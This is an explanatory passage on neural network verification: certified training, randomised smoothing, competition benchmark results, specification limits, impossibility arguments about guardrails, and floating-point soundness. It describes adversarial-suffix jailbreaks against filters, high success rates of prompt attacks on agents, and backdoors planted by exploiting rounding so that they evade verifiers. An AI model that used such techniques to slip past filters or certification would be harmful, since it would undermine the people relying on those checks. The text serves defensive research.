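Certified training is meant to produce weights that make proofs easy. During training, a simple verifier checks the region around each example and calculates a lower bound on how far the right class's score is ahead of the others. The loss depends on this bound, whereas ordinary training calculates the loss from the network's output on the example itself. Gradient descent can improve interval bounds because they involve only additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so the effect of each weight on them can be calculated.

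Adversarial training is a simpler method that searches for counterexamples and adds them to the training data. It often makes counterexamples harder to find, but Singh and colleagues note that in most cases a verifier still can't prove the resulting network safe.

Certified training can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs by 3 and −2 and adds the results. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the sum can change by up to 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. Training can narrow this range by making the weights smaller, but the sum then also changes less in response to differences that matter. When the verifier's bounds are loose, training may shrink the weights more than robustness requires. Singh and colleagues report that more precise verifiers make the loss hard to minimise because their calculations are complicated. Any verifier also adds computation to training, since it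 has to run at every step.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. A network that labels every picture "cat" is robust on every input, but its certified accuracy can be no higher than the share of test pictures that show cats. Each proof covers every input in the region around one test picture, but certified accuracy is a statistic about the test pictures, so using it to predict results on new pictures requires the usual sampling assumptions.

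### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's weights. It takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier assigns a picture the class that the base classifier gives most often to copies of the picture with random noise added. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

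Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the most common class, A, for a noisy copy. Let p_B be the highest probability of any other class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier returns A for every picture closer to the original than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

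Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The radius comes from the worst case, in which the base classifier switches from A to B at a flat boundary and the picture moves straight towards it. At the start, 99% of the noisy copies are on A's side, so the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. After the picture moves 0.5, or one standard deviation, the boundary is 1.326 standard deviations away and about 91% of the copies are still on A's side. After it moves 1.16 in total, the picture is on the boundary and the two classes are tied. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics, shows that no base classifier with the same starting probabilities can make A lose its lead over a shorter distance, so the radius is safe for all of them.

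The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier. In the example, the base classifier gives a different answer for 1% of the noisy copies, and it may also be wrong about other pictures extremely close to the original. It could even be wrong about the original picture, and the smoothed classifier would still return A because the base classifier gives a different answer for so few of the copies. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier but uses the base classifier to save time has no guarantee.

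We can't calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so we estimate it by running the base classifier on a sample of noisy copies. If it gives A for all 1,000 copies, then by the 3/n rule p_A is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. Every other class then has a probability of at most 0.3%, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.37. With 100,000 copies and the same perfect result, the radius is 2.01, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by less than half.

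The result covers every picture within the radius, but only with the stated confidence. It doesn't depend on which pictures people will use later, because the tester draws the noise, just as the tester draws the random values when checking a polynomial identity. If someone certifies 1,000 pictures at 95% confidence, they could expect up to about 50 of the certificates to be wrong. Replacing 3/n with 6.9/n gives 99.9% confidence and lowers that number to one. In use, the smoothed classifier must also estimate its most common class from a limited number of noisy copies, so it has a small chance of returning a different class.

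Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same. But noisier pictures are harder to classify, so p_A usually falls. Developers often train the base classifier on noisy pictures to limit this drop. Since the method needs only the base classifier's outputs, it also works for networks too large for other verifiers, though every answer requires running the network many times.

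## Which properties can be verified and which cannot

A verifier can only check a property that someone has written as a formula over a network's inputs and outputs. This is easy for some tasks. Suppose N, the three-unit network, calculates a water bill from the amount of water used. The bill should never fall as usage rises, and it doesn't, because none of N's pieces slopes downwards. This property is called monotonicity, and its formula compares two runs of the same network, one on x and one on a larger number. For many tasks that people care about more, nobody knows how to write the formula.

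### Properties with a formula

Database designers need monotonicity from networks that estimate how many records a query will match, since a broader query can't match fewer records. For networks that predict where a record is stored, they need a limit on the error, which means the output must lie in a given range. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the 2026 competition's benchmark of such networks. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of their properties require the estimate to lie in a certain range whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges. Seven verifiers settled all 62 properties of these networks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

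The best-known safety rules concern ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice and gives the one with the lowest score. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The rule covers a range of encounters, not just a small neighbourhood of one recorded encounter. Early verifiers took between seconds and days on these rules, and sometimes never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of rule and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

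Even if the advice obeys every rule, the aircraft could still collide, because that depends on how they move afterwards. A control certificate covers what happens over time. Suppose half the water in a tank drains every minute, and a controller then adds ReLU(4 − w) units, where w was the level at the start of the minute. The level must stay between 2 and 8. We only have to check a single minute:

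- If w is between 2 and 4, the next level is w/2 + 4 − w = 4 − w/2, which is between 2 and 3.
- If w is between 4 and 8, the controller adds nothing and the next level is w/2, which is between 2 and 4.

If the level is in the permitted range, the next level is therefore also in that range, and by induction so is every later one. For harder tasks, a second network defines a set of safe states. The verifier must then prove that every state in the set obeys the safety limits and that the system never leaves the set.

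The cersyve benchmark contains certificates of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables, and each property covers the whole bounded state space. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve properties and refuted the other six. Another benchmark tests the stability of a small drone using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step as the drone settles. α,β-CROWN and a verifier called Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest, while no other verifier proved any. The proofs show only that the controller stabilises an imitation of the drone, because the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them.

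Verifiers can also prove how far two networks can disagree. We join N₁ and N₂ into one network that passes the same x to both, then use the verifier to check whether any x in the region makes |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| at least α. Repeating this for different values of α narrows down the largest disagreement. Researchers have used this to choose between networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each network they averaged its largest disagreements with the others, discarded the quarter of the networks with the highest averages, and repeated the process. They reasoned that correct networks have to agree, while wrong ones can be wrong in different ways. They tested the method on two standard control problems, on an internet congestion controller, and on networks for arithmetic. The remaining networks generalised well beyond the training data, and the method selected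 better networks than gradient searches for disagreement or measures of the networks' uncertainty did.

However, the verifier proves only that the networks agree, and they may all be wrong. For example, the smallest-weight networks in Hanin's theorem that fit the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3 all output 44 for the square of 10, instead of 100.

### How large the networks and regions are

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers, with 24 benchmarks in its main track and six in an extended one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered the year before, when the main track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had nine. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances and scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Its developers built it in two months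 with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. PyRAT was third with 1,814.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance check | 0.5–68 million | 5 | small range for each input | 8 | 12 | 1 |
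| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | −2 to 2 for each input | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera shifts of about 0.00001 m or turns of about 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | ±1 to ±15 for each colour value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | ±1/255 for each colour value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
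| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | box around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 94% doesn't measure how often verification would work on networks in general, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its networks and regions. They often also remove instances that a simple method can settle. For the vision transformers, they removed instances that were easy to prove and images for which a search had found a counterexample. Without those images, it is hard to catch a verifier that wrongly returns "proved". One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

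The regions around images are small. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ±1/255 lets each value change by one step. Even so, if an image has 3,072 values and each can change by up to two steps, the region contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. But moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel often changes many values by far more than two steps, which puts the result outside the region.

In the moving-camera benchmark, the typical shift is a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one centimetre of movement along a line would take 500 ranges of this size, and a camera can also turn and move in other directions. The verifier receives only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and these limits also allow images that no camera position produces. A proof for every image within the limits covers the real views, but a counterexample may be an image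 the camera could never produce.

Ladner and colleagues also give figures for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. One correctly classified 8,354 of 10,000 test pictures (a standard accuracy of 83.54%) from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. α,β-CROWN proved that 6,604 of those correct answers were robust to changes of up to 2/255 (a certified accuracy of 66.04%). The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 658 pictures. If the network classified all 658 correctly, the other 1,092 correct answers had counterexamples.

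A wider version of the same network had a standard accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 pictures. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%, so the wider one is not necessarily less robust. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts took about 35 days of computing.

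Training a network to be certified over larger regions lowers its accuracy even on unaltered pictures. Kaulen trained another network with the narrower design for changes of up to 8/255. Its standard accuracy was 57.19% and its certified accuracy was 35.49%.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

α,β-CROWN settled every property of the network with 138 million parameters, but it left more than a third of the transformer properties unsettled, although those networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The number of parameters tells us little about the number of units whose state is undecided in a region, which is what forces a verifier to split.

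In VGGNet-16, a large network, the number of parameters in a layer is only weakly related to the number of units. The first layer applies 64 small filters, each with 27 weights, at every position of a 224-by-224 picture, so just 1,728 weights produce 3.2 million units. A later layer has about 103 million weights, three-quarters of the network's total, but only 4,096 units.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the region of inputs being checked. A change to one pixel affects three of the 150,528 inputs, and many units in the first layers don't receive those inputs. Other units receive them but stay either on or off throughout the region. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can also cut their square of inputs into small pieces. Cutting up a region with 3,072 inputs this way is infeasible, because halving the range of every input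 produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on the network's operations. Attention in a transformer multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such a product are often loose. The difficulty can also differ between two networks that compute the same function. The tool ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that more of its units are undecided, without changing its outputs.

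*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* spreads a network's weights over several graphics processors. This didn't solve the memory problem in the paper's experiments with branch and bound, because the main demand on memory came from the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for the network's units.

### When nobody can write the formula

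Suppose we want to prove that a car's vision network detects every pedestrian. The output condition is easy to write, since the score for "pedestrian" must exceed some threshold. The input condition is as hard to write as Bollig's definition of a dog, because it has to include people in the rain, behind a parked van or in a carnival costume.

"The model is honest" is even harder to express as a formula. An honest statement is roughly one that the speaker believes, so the formula would have to refer to the model's beliefs, and there is no agreed way to read these from its weights. A formula over the tokens alone (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) can't be enough, because the same answer, such as "The shop is open", may be honest in the morning and a lie in the evening.

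When developers cannot write down the property they want, they prove a related one that they can, such as local robustness. If a person has confirmed that a picture shows a pedestrian, slightly altered copies presumably show one too, so developers try to prove that the network gives all of those copies the same label. But the next photograph from a car's camera will almost certainly differ from every labelled example by more than the proof covers.

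A trained network can also define the region. In the image-generator benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle meant to be at that distance from the camera. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property is that this estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. A proof can cover infinitely many pictures, but the property still holds if the generator puts the vehicle too close and the second network overestimates its distance by about the same amount.

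In the sentence benchmark, a box of numbers stands in for the set of sentences that people have in mind. One of its two datasets consists of questions to a chatbot, and a classifier has to recognise when someone is asking whether the chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't. The other dataset consists of medical questions. The developers changed characters and words in each sentence and used a language model to rephrase it. Another network, Sentence-BERT, turned each version into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The box is the smallest 30-dimensional one that contains the embeddings of all the versions. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

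With two dimensions instead of 30, three versions of a sentence might have the embeddings (1, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2). The smallest box containing them runs from 1 to 4 in the first dimension and from 1 to 3 in the second. It includes the corner (4, 3), which may not be the embedding of any sentence, or may belong to one with a different meaning. A fourth version with the embedding (4.5, 2) would fall outside the box even if it had the same meaning. In 30 dimensions a box has more than a billion corners, so a few dozen sentences leave nearly all of it empty.

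α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence anyone could type that leads to it. A proof, on the other hand, covers a new rewording only if its embedding falls inside the box. We can easily check this for one sentence by running Sentence-BERT on it, but we can't prove it for all sentences with the same meaning without a formula for meaning.

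### What people can certify for large language models

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify about 60% of pictures correctly. Their designers made them small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one so that verifiers could handle them. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has about 100,000 times as many parameters. Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper on a method called ZonoGPT, whose title presents it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

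Some properties of language models can be written as formulas. For example, we could list four acceptable synonyms for each word of a 20-word prompt and require the model's next token to be the same for all 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) versions of the prompt. But a proof of this property would cover only one token. The model adds each token to its input before it computes the next, so a proof about a long answer has to account for every way the answer could continue.

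Proving something about a filter in front of the model can be much easier than proving it about the model itself. Aounon Kumar and colleagues described one such method, erase-and-check, in 2023. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker tries to disguise the request by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the disguise always fails. With 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ endings of 20 tokens, and the proof covers them all without analysing any weights.

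The guarantee depends on the filter recognising the bare request, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases that request. Each harmless prompt also has up to 21 chances to set off a false alarm.

Only statistical guarantees are available for a model's general behaviour. They depend on a judge to recognise harm, so the lack of a formula for harm is a problem for them too.

People can also certify what a model produces instead of the model itself, as they did with Claude's proofs about software libraries. This works for outputs with a precise specification, such as many programs, but not for advice to a patient.

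### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their specification covers effects in the world, such as whether anyone gets hurt, so it doesn't need a formula over pixels or tokens. A world model connects an AI system's outputs to those effects.

In the tank example, the world model is that half the water drains every minute, the specification is that the level stays between 2 and 8, and the verification took two lines. If three-quarters of the real tank's water drained every minute instead, a level of 4 would fall to 1 within a minute, below the specified minimum. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the model would no longer describe the real tank.

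Andrew Dickson's critical 2024 essay centres on the argument that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a model of the human body or of society precise enough to prove that an AI system's actions won't cause serious harm to either. Even a perfect model, he argued, would need more detailed measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can obtain. He also doubted that AI would improve such modelling enough before dangerous systems arrived.

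Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered several such criticisms in 2025. Supporters point out that a world model can include uncertainty and that the guarantee can be a bound on a probability. They also suggest starting with limited applications rather than a model of everything.

The tank shows how a cautious model helps. Suppose we know only that between none and half of the water drains each minute, and that the share may vary. From a level between 2 and 4, the next level is between 2 and 4. From a level between 4 and 8, it is between 2 and 8. The controller is still safe, even though we don't know the exact share. But if the share could be up to three-quarters, this controller would fail, and a verifier would have to reject it. The more possibilities a world model allows, the fewer useful systems can pass verification. The effects of a new drug on every patient are so poorly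 understood that no drug might pass under a model cautious enough to be true.

AI has since made proofs about software far easier to produce, which weakens part of the case for doubting that AI can help. But the world model in that work described a computer, which engineers design to follow exact rules, and we have no equivalent set of rules for bodies or societies.

In 2024 the British research agency ARIA started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple, to develop tools for world models and proofs and try them in areas such as electricity grids. The 2026 competition tested automatic verification on a power-grid benchmark, which joins networks that predict how to run a grid to formulas for power flow and for the limits on generators, lines and voltages. The verifier has to prove that the worst violation of those limits stays within a tolerance while up to 402 inputs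 vary. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, refuted six and left one unsettled. The proofs give guarantees about physical quantities, but only for small changes around a known pattern of demand, and the benchmark's designers note that these changes don't exactly match physical laws.

### What Rice's theorem excludes

Some people argue that verifying the safety of advanced AI is impossible in principle, often citing Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

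A program is safe, in this example, if it never deletes a certain file. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. For any program P that can't touch the file, we can write a program Q that runs P and then deletes the file. Q is safe exactly when P runs forever, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a program is safe could also decide, for every such P, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

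The theorem leaves a lot of room. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A verifier may also return "unknown" for some programs and be right about all the others. And the theorem relies on programs that might run forever, while a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs always finishes. Branch and bound can decide the usual properties of such networks if it has enough time, so the obstacle there is cost. (Transformers on strings of unlimited length are different, and for them the problem can be undecidable.)

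*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) still allows for a rulebook that certifies many, but not all, safe programs and no unsafe ones. We could then run only the programs it certifies, though we would reject some safe ones.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. It concludes that no algorithm can certify in advance that a verified safety property will survive the next modification, and that having one general AI system supervise another leaves the same problem with the supervisor. This is right for arbitrary modifications. But a system could be built to accept only modifications that come with a machine-checked proof that the property survives, though it would then reject many harmless changes along with the dangerous ones. The paper describes such strategies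 as choosing a trade-off between safety and generality.

### The NIST proof about guardrails

The paper behind a June 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proves a different result from the one NIST described. NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It said the proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to AI and implies that some prompt will always make a system disregard its rules.

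Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks a set of unacceptable prompts and a checker that verifies proofs about those prompts. His main theorem is that, for any checker, some true statement about the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker accepts. He uses a statement of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt.

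The argument comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Suppose a program searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some blocked prompt x can't be the output of any program of a million bits or fewer, and then outputs x. Suppose also that this program is 10,020 bits long, with 10,000 bits for the search and the checker and 20 to store the number one million. If the checker ever accepted such a proof, the program would output x, and the proved statement would be false. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never accept such a proof. But the statement is true for nearly all blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits.

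This argument about how far we can compress a string is sound, but it doesn't show that any prompt gets past a filter. In Vassilev's set-up, x belongs to the set of prompts that the policy blocks, and the unprovable statement about x's shortest program doesn't change that.

We can test the wider claim with a simple system. Suppose a water company's chatbot accepts only prompts that are whole numbers of up to six digits, and replies with the bill. Its filter is one finite rule, and we can prove that nothing else gets through. Chaitin's argument also applies to the prompts this filter blocks, but it doesn't help an attacker. A theorem about every set of guardrails has to cover even a chatbot this limited.

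Vassilev also has a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This version has a further problem. The limit leaves only finitely many blocked prompts, so a checker could contain a table of the length of each one's shortest program and verify every true statement of the kind the proof uses. There is then no contradiction, because the search program contains the checker and the table makes that program too long to count as short. Such a table would be far too large to build, but the theorem is about every possible checker, including impractical ones.

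A different argument does rule out perfect filters for some systems, where a perfect filter blocks every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot can run programs of any length, and someone asks it to run a program P and then reveal a dangerous recipe. The chatbot reveals the recipe only if P finishes, and no filter can determine whether every possible program finishes. A filter could still stop all such attacks by blocking every prompt that contains a program, but it would block harmless prompts too. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed many theorems of this type and found that some are too specific or make hidden assumptions that limit where they apply.

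NIST recommends that developers constantly search for prompts that break their systems, update the guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed. This advice doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems, and past attacks are good evidence for it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks against AI agents succeeded almost every time. He also explains that filters struggle with ordinary language because a request like "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

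## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

Most neural network verifiers prove properties of a function of real numbers, but the phone or car that uses the network runs a program that rounds nearly every intermediate result. A property proved for the function can therefore be false for the program. The verifier is also a program, and its own bugs or rounding errors can lead it to return "proved" for a property that is false even for the real-number function.

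### What rounding does

The main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. These have 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Near 100,000,000 the gap is 8. A computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 has to round the result back to 100,000,000. Hence

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

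With real numbers, both lines give 1. A car that brakes whenever this sum is positive would brake with the second order of operations but not with the first.

Rounding causes the same problem with smaller numbers close to a decision boundary. Between 8 and 16, adjacent 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart. Suppose a classifier's scores for two classes are 10.0000003 and 10. In 32 bits both scores become 10, and the program's choice depends on how it breaks ties. A verifier could correctly prove that the function scores the first class higher, yet the program might choose the second.

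Rounding can also break a property that doesn't involve a boundary. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of 32-bit inputs for which the computed value does fall. At x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, adding 1 should give 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers are spaced twice as far apart above 16 as just below it, so the program rounds the sum up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large, and the result drops to 0.93749994.

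Such failures seem to be uncommon in ordinary small networks. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier verification competition into C code and ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 false properties. The counterexamples still worked for 206 of the properties. Checking how many of the proofs still hold for the C code is not as simple.

### When the deployment undoes the certificate

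Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the final range contains the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this range can still exclude the deployed network's output.

The sum above shows why. If the verifier adds 1 first, it finds that 100,000,000 + 1 lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so the final result lies between 0 and 8, a range that contains both possible answers. If it subtracts first, nothing needs rounding and it concludes that the result is exactly 1, but a deployed program that adds first will return 0. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the rounding happens in the deployed program.

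Developers often don't know in advance the order in which a program will add numbers. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On a graphics processor, it can also vary from run to run.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. An extra unit computes a sum whose rounded value depends on the precision or the order of addition, and this value switches the network between normal and wrong answers. One backdoored version was right on 98.11% of test images when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but on only 0.11% when the same processor and library handled one at a time.

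They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected this backdoor, but none detected the one that depended on precision or the hardest one that depended on order. For a backdoor of medium difficulty, four configurations succeeded, which the researchers put down to luck. (None of the eight deployment settings they tried triggered the hardest backdoor, although some order of addition would.)

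The experiment shows that a certificate gives no protection against a supplier who knows how the customer will run the network. It doesn't measure how often an honest developer's certificate fails, because these networks contain weights chosen to make rounding matter. Szász and colleagues also cite work that produced misclassified inputs just by changing the order of operations.

### Bounds that include the rounding

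If the deployed program always does its arithmetic in the same known order and precision, the verifier can follow the same steps, rounding outwards, and its range will contain the program's result. Szász and colleagues prove this for interval arithmetic. They also show that when the order is unknown, no simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, always finds the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

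However, a looser bound covers every order at once. Rounding to the nearest 32-bit number changes a result by at most one part in 2²⁴. In a sum of n numbers, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order, so the total error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 50, the error bound is 0.003. A verifier could widen its range by that much and still prove any property that holds with a comfortable margin. For the sum with 100,000,000 in it, the error bound is about 24. A verifier that widened its range by that much could prove very little and would return "unknown", which is the right answer for a network with a planted backdoor.

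Anyone relying on such a bound has to trust that the hardware keeps 24 binary digits at every step, that no number grows too large to store, and that the library computes the sum the bound covers. Some libraries compute convolutions by a different method, which produces different intermediate numbers. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, so additions are exact in any order unless they overflow.

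PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, and Szász and colleagues didn't test it. Its developers describe it as sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

### Verifying the code itself

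Verifiers for ordinary software already account for rounded arithmetic, so another option is to write the network as a C program and check it with one of them. Manino and colleagues built 912 such programs, from single functions such as SoftSign up to networks with 170,000 parameters. They paired each program with a property that they either believe to be true or know to be false.

If a program has one input, a computer can often settle whether the proof holds for the program that runs by trying all 4.3 billion or so 32-bit numbers. This is possible because rounding leaves only finitely many inputs. The three-unit network N has about 1.08 billion possible inputs between 0 and 3, and a computer could run through all of them. With two inputs, there are too many combinations to try.

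Eight software verifiers each had 15 minutes per program. Across all runs, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% incorrect, and the rest inconclusive. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. Only PeSCo reported false properties as proved, which it did in ten cases.

The eight verifiers did best on single layers, solving 42% of the programs on average. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs containing control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and the other seven tools solved none. α,β-CROWN handles networks thousands of times larger, but its proofs assume real-number arithmetic.

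Even a correct verdict depends on the maths library. The C language doesn't fix the last digit of functions such as the exponential, so a proof that assumes correct rounding may not hold with a library that rounds differently. Manino and colleagues added the library's code to the programs. CBMC and Pinaka then made far fewer mistakes, but most of the verdicts from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong. The user also has to trust that the compiler is correct and that the device runs this C code rather than a faster version of the network.

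### How the competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a verifier's answer. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Suppose N must stay below 9.00005 for every x between 0 and 3. It does, because its highest value there is 9. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a verifier could submit x = 3.0001, where N returns 9.0005. The tolerance effectively extends the property to inputs up to 3.0001, so the judges would have to accept this counterexample as well as another verifier's proof of the original property.

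Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, on an ordinary processor. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any verifier that claimed a proof loses 150 points, the value of 15 correct answers.

If the output falls short by no more than 0.0001, as N's does at x = 3, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't count against a verifier that claimed a proof, so two contradictory answers can both score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and another version of it might give the opposite result in a borderline case.

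The table shows the incorrect results in the main track. The counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Incorrect or unsupported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on planted counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
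| SuperSimple | 14 | logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generator |
| CORA | 1 | logical formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | planted counterexamples |
| Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 | |

Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and has since fixed it. SobolBox uses samples and an optimiser to estimate the range of outputs, and its developer says that its "proofs" are unsound.

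The organisers usually notice a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns ten points, so a verifier with a zero in this table may still have made mistakes.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Two of the benchmarks avoid this problem. One consists of networks built from 100 logical formulas, using a method much like the 3-SAT construction that proved verification is hard. Half of the formulas can be made true, and the designers know which. For those formulas, the network's output can reach the threshold of 1 but not exceed it, so a small numerical error may hide the counterexample.

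The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where the usual searches tend to miss them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, and α,β-CROWN made its only main-track error on it.

Benchmarks with known answers have also improved software verifiers. When Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC on their programs, they found a sharp rise in wrong verdicts around 2022 and 2023. A faulty implementation of an unrelated algorithm had caused the rise, and nobody noticed the fault until an early version of the benchmark came out. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved more programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version got none wrong but solved fewer than half as many.

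A benchmark like this is still only a test of the verifier. Developers can fix the bugs it exposes, but others can remain in code that its networks never reach. We also have to trust some of the benchmark's expected answers. Manino and colleagues could confirm the counterexamples by running their translated networks on them, but they had to rely on the original verifiers for the properties labelled true.

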